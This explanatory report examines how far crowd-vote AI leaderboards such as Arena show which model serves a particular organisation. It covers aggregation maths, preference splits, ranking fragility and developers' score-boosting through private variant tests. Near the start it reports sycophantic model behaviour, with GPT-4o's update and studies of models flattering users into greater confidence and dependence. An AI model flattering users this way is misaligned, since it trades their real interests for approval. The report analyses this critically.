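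The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good.

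A better sample would not have solved this problem, because the test already used real users of the product asking their own questions, the kind of evidence the insurer would want. OpenAI's account shows that user tests can miss a serious fault, but it doesn't measure how much harm the update did, so it doesn't show how often what users like differs from what benefits them.

Experiments can compare how people rate a model's answers with how those answers affect them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced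 that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model would probably have won on a voting site. The study measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later made up, and the other person in the conflict might have rated the advice differently.

People can misjudge practical benefits too. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers knew the code and had just done the work, but they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

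That slowdown is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect (METR, 2026). METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools. According to Bowley's *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), one reason is that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't join a control group without it. METR notes in a progress report that many also run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures their output well. METR thinks that AI tools probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than its estimates.

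People may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, even if it no longer slows them down. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. Nobody timed the respondents, so their answers could be right, but METR gives reasons to doubt figures this large. An insurer that asked its claims handlers whether a model saved them time would also be unable to tell from their answers alone whether it did.

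### When liking is the benefit

For some uses, liking a response and benefiting from it are nearly the same thing. If someone asks for a limerick and laughs at it, the limerick has worked, and no expert can overrule that. The same goes for the tone of a birthday message. Arena argues that rewarding style is legitimate even in general chat, because people want a chatbot to communicate well, but it worries that an attractive style can hide errors.

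Companionship is a less clear case. Someone who feels less lonely after a conversation has gained something real, and their own report is the best evidence of it. But a companion that people enjoy in one conversation may be bad for them over several months, particularly if it agrees with everything they say. A vote after one exchange can't measure that later effect. Asking the same people again after a few months would give better evidence, though it would miss those who had stopped using the product.

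Even the insurer has reason to care whether policyholders like an answer, because they may ignore a correct one that they find cold or confusing, or phone the call centre anyway. If two models' answers match the policy equally well and both models follow the same rules, the insurer could reasonably choose the one its policyholders prefer.

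## What is lost when different people's votes are averaged?

The policyholders may not all prefer the same model. Some may want a two-line answer and others a full explanation, and Arena's visitors presumably differ in similar ways. A crowd score averages over these differences, so it doesn't show which people a model suits. It can also rank a model above one that most voters prefer.

### Two groups of voters and three models

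Suppose 60% of a site's voters rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The site shows every pair of models equally often, and everyone votes according to their own ranking.

| Model | Share of votes against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Model Y has the best average win rate, although 60% of voters prefer model X to Y. Y leads because a third model, Z, loses every vote against Y but wins 40% of the votes against X. If Z's developer withdraws it, only the contest between X and Y remains, and X leads with 60% even though no voter has changed their mind.

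Suppose the insurer's policyholders all belong to the smaller group. With Z gone, the site's top model is X, which they like least of the three. When Z was still there, the top model was Y, their favourite. That match was luck, because the same ranking put Y above the larger group's first choice.

A service that must give one model to the whole population might reasonably prefer Y, which nobody ranks last, to X, which 40% rank last. But the insurer can't tell from the averages that there are two groups, let alone which one its policyholders resemble.

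### Why a Bradley–Terry fit behaves this way

The Bradley–Terry software settles on strengths at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the formula predicted too few wins for X, a slightly higher strength for X would make the votes more probable, and the software would keep going. When all pairs meet equally often, this means that for every model i

sum over opponents j of the predicted P(i beats j) = sum over opponents j of i's actual share of votes against j

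The left side grows with the strength of i. A model with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher strength. (Adding a half to both sides, for an imaginary contest of each model with itself, makes the sums comparable between models.)

For X, Y and Z, the fit puts Y about 53 points above X on Arena's scale, and X about 216 points above Z. The formula predicts that Y beats X in 58% of votes, but Y got 40%. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results, so the fit matches the averages and gets the individual pairs wrong.

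Ranking candidates by their average share against all the others is a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, usually with the same formula. They proved that fitting this formula to enough comparisons of evenly sampled pairs puts the options in Borda order, whatever the "hidden context". That term covers anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the voter's income or what they wanted the answer for.

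Arena samples pairs unevenly, but it reweights the votes to correct for this, using a formula that Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues set out in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). The Borda result should therefore hold approximately for Arena's list. Withdrawing one model from a list of 427 will rarely matter as much as withdrawing Z did, because each opponent is a small part of the average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the order fitted to pooled votes matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. The two orders can differ when one kind of person reacts strongly to one kind of answer.

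### Strength of feeling

The paper's example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. The company that makes it asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training on their choices teaches the assistant to leave the grant out.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 80 of 100 students each lose 1 unit of value by reading a paragraph that is irrelevant to them, and the other 20 each gain 20 units from it. Including the paragraph produces a net gain of 320 units, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. If the 20 students gained only 2 units each, including it would produce a net loss of 40 units, and the vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit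 from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more, since a small group with extreme preferences could then decide for everyone, which might be dangerous.

Repeated votes by the same person would recover some information about how strongly that person prefers one model. Someone who slightly prefers model A will pick it a little more than half the time as the answers vary, and someone who strongly prefers it will pick it almost every time. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B 73% of the time, and the other 30% choose A only 2% of the time. A narrowly wins the pooled vote with 52%. But if an analyst converts each group's rate into an Elo rating gap and averages the gaps across all the people, B leads by about 80 points.

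One vote per person can't reveal this, however many people vote. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats would be enough when the same person compares the same two models on the same task. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between any two models, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. Arena's data fall far short of this design. As Aiyer and Shao point out, the votes from early 2024 averaged fewer than three per voter, spread over different prompts and models.

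The method also treats consistent votes as a sign of strong feeling, which they may not be. A policyholder who finds emoji mildly silly might reject them every time, while one who badly needs a correct answer might pick the wrong one half the time because they can't tell which is correct.

### Different crowds with the same votes

Even exact vote shares for every pair of models may not show how preferences differ within a crowd. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two imaginary populations judging six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with more mixed rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same split of votes in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit produces the same scores. A shortlist of the top three includes each person's favourite in the second population,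 but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of people like least.

This matters to an organisation that uses the public list to choose a few models to test. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for a shortlist of k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer some excluded model to every model on the shortlist. For a shortlist of five, the limit is a fifth of users.

The researchers tested Arena's ranking against this standard with simulated voters, because real voters never rank all the models. They took the top 20 models in the 2025 release of Arena votes and created a group of voters for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, using the category's ranking as the group's typical view. When voters stayed close to their group's ranking, the shortlists of four and five models failed the standard. With moderate variation only the shortlist of five failed, and with a lot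 of variation none did. A buyer could take this as a reason to test at least one model that a minority of voters strongly prefers. The simulation is weak evidence of how often real minorities lose out, because its groups represent kinds of prompt rather than kinds of people, and the researchers chose how much the voters vary.

### Do five rankings describe the crowd?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, tried to find such groups in real votes from the 2025 release, which has 89,193 votes with a winner across 52 models and 116 languages. They conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading because it mixes groups that agree internally but conflict with each other.

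One of their main figures is that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. The figure means that the more popular model in a pair won about 64% of the time on average. If it wins 64 of 100 votes, the 36 votes against it cancel 36 of the votes for it, which makes 72. Voters with identical tastes could produce the same result, because the weaker of two similar models will often give the better answer. Individual votes are noisy too. Even LMSYS's two experts disagreed on 10% to 20% of battles in pairings where one model was much stronger.

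The abstract also describes the top 50 models as nearly indistinguishable, with none having more than a 53% chance of beating another. That figure comes from a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's site in May 2026. Moondra and colleagues converted the gap to a probability with a formula based on powers of e, but Arena's scale uses powers of ten, which gives 57%. In the 2025 votes they analysed, the gap is 268 points, which gives first place a 66% chance of beating fiftieth even with their formula.

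The evidence for separate groups comes from splitting the votes by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of these. Fitting a separate ranking to each group with at least 50 votes gave 389 rankings, including the global one. The gap between the best and worst models was far larger within languages than in the global ranking, by about two orders of magnitude according to the abstract.

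They then looked for a small set of rankings that would account for most of the votes:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 65%. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning model at least that chance of winning.
2. Find the ranking that covers the most votes and put it in the set.
3. Ignore the votes it covers, and add the ranking that covers the most of those left.
4. Repeat until the set covers the target share of votes, such as 95%.

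This greedy method may miss the smallest possible set, but there is a proven limit on how much larger its set can be. Moondra and colleagues also ran a slower search that sometimes found a set with one fewer ranking. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

The 96% is much less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. Nothing ties a ranking to its own language, so a ranking fitted to Thai votes can cover a vote cast in English. The ranking is also chosen after the result of the vote is known. If five rankings were in random order and each made confident predictions about every pair of models, each would have a 50% chance of favouring the winner of a given vote. All five would be wrong only (1/2)^5, or about 3%, of the time, so they would cover about 97% of the votes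 despite containing no information about anyone's preferences. The global ranking does badly on this test mainly because it rarely gives any model a 65% chance.

Ranking models from a small group of votes produces unjustified confidence. Fifty votes involve 100 appearances, or about two for each of 52 models. If a model wins both of its battles, the strength that best fits the data is infinite, and the published number depends on where the software stops. Moondra and colleagues give an example in a footnote. In the votes on Italian creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat one of Amazon's Nova models. The fit ranked all four models even though no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

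The covering method favours confident rankings. At the 65% threshold, it selected the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. These are unlikely to represent the five main kinds of Arena voter. A second set contains six models and supposedly covers twice as many votes as the global top six, but it relies on the same group rankings.

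Moondra and colleagues also report that group rankings predict their own group's votes better than the global ranking does. But they tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. With 51 adjustable gaps between models and as few as 50 votes, a good fit is almost guaranteed. Predictions from the task rankings, which were fitted to much larger groups, looked about as cautious as those from the global ranking. So the results could be due to the groups' size as easily as their language.

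Comparing the language groups with random groups of the same sizes would help separate the two explanations. The paper's charts include random groups, and their spreads are smaller than those of the language groups. But the paper doesn't give the size of the random groups, and if each has several thousand votes, they can't be fairly compared with a language that has 60.

Some of the differences between languages are probably real, since a model can write well in English and badly in Arabic. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last in votes cast in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic. The study doesn't establish how large such differences are. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that without voters' identities they can't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

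### Rankings for individual voters

An older release of Arena votes, from 2023, does identify each voter by a number. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used this release to rank about 20 models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. It then calculated the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the global one.

The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, under which 57% of users were below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global ranking is misleading for most people, and suggest that Bradley–Terry detects personal preferences that Elo smooths away.

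Both figures come from the same votes by the same people, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between them. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, which limits the effect of a fluke result. Bradley–Terry has no such limit unless the analyst adds one, so a model that won its only two battles can rank first. A correlation near zero is more likely to mean that the fit is unreliable because there are too few votes than that users' preferences are unrelated to the crowd's.

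The Elo figure needs a comparison too, because noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if all the users agreed. The average user in the study had 59 different prompts, so each model appeared about six times. Suppose that everyone shares the same preferences and that the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 points. A model 100 points above average should win 64% of its battles, or 14 percentage points more than half. Over six battles, chance alone typically moves its win rate by about 20 points. The expected correlation with the true order is roughly

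signal / √(signal² + noise²) = 14 / √(14² + 20²) = 0.57

For a user with only 25 votes, each model appears two or three times, the noise rises to about 32 points, and the expected correlation falls to 0.40. The reported 0.43 lies between the two expected correlations, so it could occur even if users did not disagree at all. But this depends on the assumed spread in the models' strengths. If that spread were twice as large, the average user's expected correlation would be nearly 0.8, and 0.43 would point to real disagreement.

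A split-half check would avoid the guesswork by randomly dividing each user's votes into two halves, making a ranking from each, and correlating the two. If r is the average correlation between halves, the reliability of a ranking based on all the votes is about 2r/(1 + r). Dividing the observed correlation with the global list by the square root of that reliability estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. If the halves correlated at 0.1, the corrected value for Elo would be about 1, meaning that users essentially agree with the crowd. If they correlated at 0.6, it would be 0.5, meaning that users have stable preferences that the global list represents poorly. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated margins of error for the average correlation, but these measure only how precise the average is, and noise in each user's ranking could still be lowering it.

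Researchers tested whether a user's topics and writing style predict their personal ranking of models. The predictions had 35% less error than giving everyone the average Elo ranking. This is only weak evidence of real differences between users, because the test used just 18 users and the researchers had chosen the design of their prediction software based on its results for those same 18.

### Signs of real disagreement

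The most direct test is whether a person's past votes help predict their next one. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran this test on 131 users from the same 2023 data. Their largest LLM judge predicted 56.7% of votes correctly without information about the user, and 62.0% when given examples of the user's earlier votes. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. They kept only prompts where personal taste seemed likely to matter and pairs of answers on which other LLM judges disagreed, so the improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Arena's votes do seem to reflect personal taste, but a handful of earlier votes reveals only a little of it.

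Fradkin and colleagues estimated which features people disagree about. Voters mostly agree on length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers when everything else is equal, but they are split on decoration. Emoji have almost no effect on the average voter, who picks the answer with emoji about 52% of the time, yet 46% of users dislike them. A user whose liking for emoji is one standard deviation above average picks that answer 75% of the time, while a user one standard deviation below average picks it 29% of the time. Tables divide people in much the same way. An average effect near zero can therefore look like indifference when it comes from two groups with opposite tastes. If an insurer's policyholders mostly belong to one of those groups, the average won't show what they prefer.

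When Fradkin and colleagues used these estimates to simulate matching models to people, 53% of users had a different best model from the average user. They note that this probably overstates how much people differ, because their statistical model treats every vote as if it came from a new person. Someone who wants a table on Monday and a plain paragraph on Tuesday is therefore counted as two people with opposite tastes.

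Evidence is firmer when groups are defined before anyone votes and are large enough to average out the noise. The age differences in Prolific's HUMAINE study are the best example so far, although they were too small to change which model ranked first.

A single scale fits the votes of the crowd as a whole surprisingly well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether the result between two models matches what their results against shared opponents imply. The match was almost exact for models from different developers. The main exception was closely related models, whose contests were more one-sided than expected. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

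Differences in taste are one possible explanation. When two models have different styles, voters who care about style split between them, but sibling models write alike, so those voters have less to disagree about. Voters might also just find it easier to spot the better of two similar answers, and Bakshi and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Correcting for the effect barely changed the ranking. Formulas that allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, hardly improved predictions of new votes.

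A reversal as stark as the one between X and Y would have shown up in this test, so such reversals are probably rare on Arena. But the test checks only whether the crowd's averages are consistent with one another, and a crowd of groups with opposing tastes can pass it. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that Arena's voters, on average, prefer a model well ahead on the list, but it still can't tell whether its own policyholders are among those who would have chosen differently.

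## How much does a model's place on the list mean?

Few models on Arena's list score much higher than the next one down. On the text list of 22 November 2026, the models in fifth to fifteenth place are within 14 points of one another. The conversion formula turns gaps in points between models into expected shares of the vote.

| Places compared | Scores | Gap | Expected share for the higher model |
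|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 3rd | 1,527 and 1,512 | 15 | 52.2% |
| 1st and 10th | 1,527 and 1,501 | 26 | 53.7% |
| 5th and 15th | 1,507 and 1,493 | 14 | 52.0% |
| 6th and 10th | 1,504 and 1,501 | 3 | 50.4% |

If a company replaced the tenth-placed model with the sixth, it could expect Arena's visitors to prefer the new model in 504 of every 1,000 votes. The top two models in the software category, which holds a third of all text votes, are even closer, with scores of 1,549 and 1,548.

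Changing a model's settings can move it further than that. Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice on the text list, in seventh place with a high reasoning setting and in thirteenth without it. The two entries are seven points apart, the same as the gap between first and second place.

Gaps this small are also hard to measure. If two models were compared only with each other and nobody voted for a tie, it would take about 9,500 votes to reduce the margin of error to seven points, and about 50,000 to reduce it to three. Scores based on small subsets of votes have much wider margins. In one subset of 51,497 votes from December 2025, Arena gave the leader a score of 1,518, plus or minus 33, based on 377 votes. Its true place could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd.

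### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so their software takes two closely ranked models and estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, including votes on battles with other opponents. It drops the votes that contribute most to the current order, recalculates all the scores exactly, and checks whether the order has changed. Every change they report is therefore confirmed by recalculation, but the method can miss a smaller set that would also change the order.

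Some votes matter far more than others because of how the Bradley–Terry fit works. Each vote pulls a model's strength up or down by

result − predicted chance of winning

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A model with a 95% chance of winning gets a pull of only +0.05 if it wins, but −0.95 if it loses. One upset cancels 19 expected wins.

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games dropped to change the leader | Share of the total |
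|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
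| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In two votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model lost to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. In the basketball result, a tiny share of games also decides which team comes first, but that doesn't mean the scores are wrong. A ranking is fragile whenever the top two competitors are nearly equal, and here they were two versions of GPT-4 Turbo released a few months apart. On the November 2026 list, which has 160 times as many votes, they are in 283rd and 284th place, in the same order. Even if the smaller sample had reversed them, a buyer would have lost very little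 by choosing the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust than the crowd's because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench's rankings were also much more robust than the crowd's when an LLM was the judge. MT-bench compares only six models, and wider gaps between them may account for much of the difference.

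### Ahead of the others, but good enough?

Crowd scores only compare models with each other, so a model can lead the list even if most of its answers are unusable. In Arena's data, the "both are bad" vote is the closest thing to a rating of answer quality on its own.

Chen and colleagues describe that vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers of quality q(A) and q(B), and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

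- If neither q(A) nor q(B) reaches r, the vote is "both are bad".
- Otherwise, the voter picks the answer with the higher quality.

When voters raise their threshold r, they reject more answers, but which answer is better doesn't change. To see whether voters' thresholds had moved, Chen and colleagues compared 1.26 million votes on unchanged models, pair by pair, from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

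During 2024, rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes had no measurable trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

Rising standards seem the most likely explanation for the increase in rejections, because people were using better and better models over the same period. Harder prompts could also have contributed, but the rise remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it also appeared among easy English prompts. It was larger, at 2.30 points a month, when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair. The log has no prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways that its difficulty tags don't capture.

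Over the same period the models improved a great deal. A typical model from the battles of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 points. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The scores alone would have led a reader to expect far fewer rejections, while the rejection rate gave no sign that the models had improved.

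The insurer couldn't tell from either figure whether its assistant is ready for policyholders, because r is the voter's threshold and the insurer has its own. Part of Arena's newer data doesn't even show whether an answer met the voter's threshold. In battles that begin partway through an ordinary chat, LMArena counts only a choice of A or B and discards the vote if the visitor skips.

The drift would also affect an insurer that asks its own staff to mark answers as acceptable or not. If approval falls from 85% in January to 80% in June, the model may have got worse or the staff may have become stricter. Chen and colleagues separated the two by estimating each month's change in strictness from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The insurer could do something similar by mixing some of January's answers, unlabelled,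 into June's batch.

An old model's place on the list can be out of date even if people's judgments of one model against another stay steady. Arena stops showing most models to visitors after a while, and their scores then rest on the questions people asked before then. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks shifting halfway through. One model, D, was weak at the early task and much better at the later one. When they retired D at the halfway point, it ended up ranked too low, and the order of the other three changed as well. A company considering a cheap older model should be wary of its rank, particularly if the model is strong at something few people asked about while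 it was being shown.

### Picking the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about what happens when developers try to raise their scores. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names. The developer sees every result, but Arena publishes a score only for a model the developer later releases. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They also found 16 Meta models on the vision list, bringing the company's total to 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the list, and they say the study grew out of that experience. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its published reply.

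Testing many variants raises the published score even if the variants are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the developer picks the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, then for 27 variants

expected top score = true score + 2.0σ

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. The size of σ depends on how many votes each variant receives. The figures below assume opponents of similar strength and the share of ties in the 2025 release of Arena votes.

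| Votes per variant | Standard error, in points | Expected excess of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |

On the November 2026 list, 11 points separate fifth place from thirteenth. A lead of that size gives a model fewer than 2 extra votes in 100 compared with an even split, and few users would notice the difference.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That's correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but the complaint still stands because a developer exploits this noise by keeping the higher score.

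They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so the crowd probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

In practice, variants differ in true strength as well as luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the gain from picking the best of 27 has two parts:

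lasting gain = 2.0 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

lucky gain = 2.0 × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ at 15 points and σ at 5, the lasting gain is about 28 points and the lucky gain about 3. Fresh votes after release remove the 3 points and leave the 28. In its reply, Arena treats the lasting gain as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. It benefits a developer who wants to please Arena's visitors, but it benefits the insurer only if whatever those visitors liked about the winning variant also makes its answers more faithful to the policy.

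A model's place on the list may not apply to the version people can download, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Meta submitted a different version to Arena in April 2025. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version, which was in 260th place by November 2026, 24 places below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

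### Training on the crowd's questions

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The large companies had more models on the site, and Arena showed some of those models far more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while one from the start-up Reka took part in at most 3.3%.

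Last month's prompts are useful because some of them are submitted again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

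| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If the judge's choices were votes, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. Arena replied that an LLM judge on 500 fixed prompts is no substitute for its visitors. The gain for a leading model would surely be smaller, since its developer has already trained it on a lot of conversation. The flat exam scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than Singh and colleagues suggest, because the model may have become better at conversation in general, which would raise its win rate but not its score on a multiple-choice exam. A test on chat prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative. The experiment does show that a developer can greatly improve a model's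 results on Arena's kind of question without improving its exam knowledge.

### Arena's reply and the rules since

Arena disputed several other points. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By its account, large companies submit more variants because they build more models. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Arena put open models' share of battles at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of that gap comes from how "open" is defined, since the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models and rises to 38.6% when models with downloadable weights are included.

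The two sides disagreed most about the size of the boost from private testing. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to rely on, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking as new votes arrive. The arithmetic above gives 12, so Arena's figure is sound for the gain from luck, but it leaves out the lasting gain from choosing the variant that voters like best.

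LMArena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began to mark the score of a model that had been through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after its release. If the early votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point excess due to luck in 3,000 votes falls to about 5 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after another 27,000. In April 2026, Arena adopted a policy to address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ (Arena, 2026). Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

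Singh and colleagues asked Arena to limit private variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It states in its policy that all developers may test multiple variants, and that it shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

Arena has a financial interest in these rules because it sells evaluations to customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). Annualised revenue from the service more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In October, investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion (HedgeCo, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

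Neither Singh and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues allege that anyone paid for a better score, and the data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* end five months before the paid service began. But a strict limit on private testing would now restrict Arena's customers. Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation on that fraction, but not how many variants a developer tried before releasing the one on the list.

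## Do crowd rankings predict results on specific tasks?

A fairly earned Arena ranking helps the insurer only if higher-ranked models also do the insurer's work better. Checking this requires results for the same models that don't come from crowd votes. Many such results exist, but they often cover different versions or settings from those Arena ranked, or come from a different month, so most fair comparisons involve only a handful of models.

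### Professional work

GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks modelled on paid professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience in their industries helped develop the tasks, which models answer with documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which each model works as an agent with access to the web and a command line. The company's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results as Elo scores. The table compares the leading scores from March, April and June with the same models' places on Arena's text list. The April places come from the bank MUFG's copy of the list, *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

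| Model | GDPval-AA score | Text list, 8 April | Text list, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,667 (March) | 6th | below 15th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,633 (March) | below 18th | below 15th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,606 (March) | 1st | 7th |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,777 (April) | – | below 15th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,753 (April) | – | 10th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 (June) | – | below 15th |

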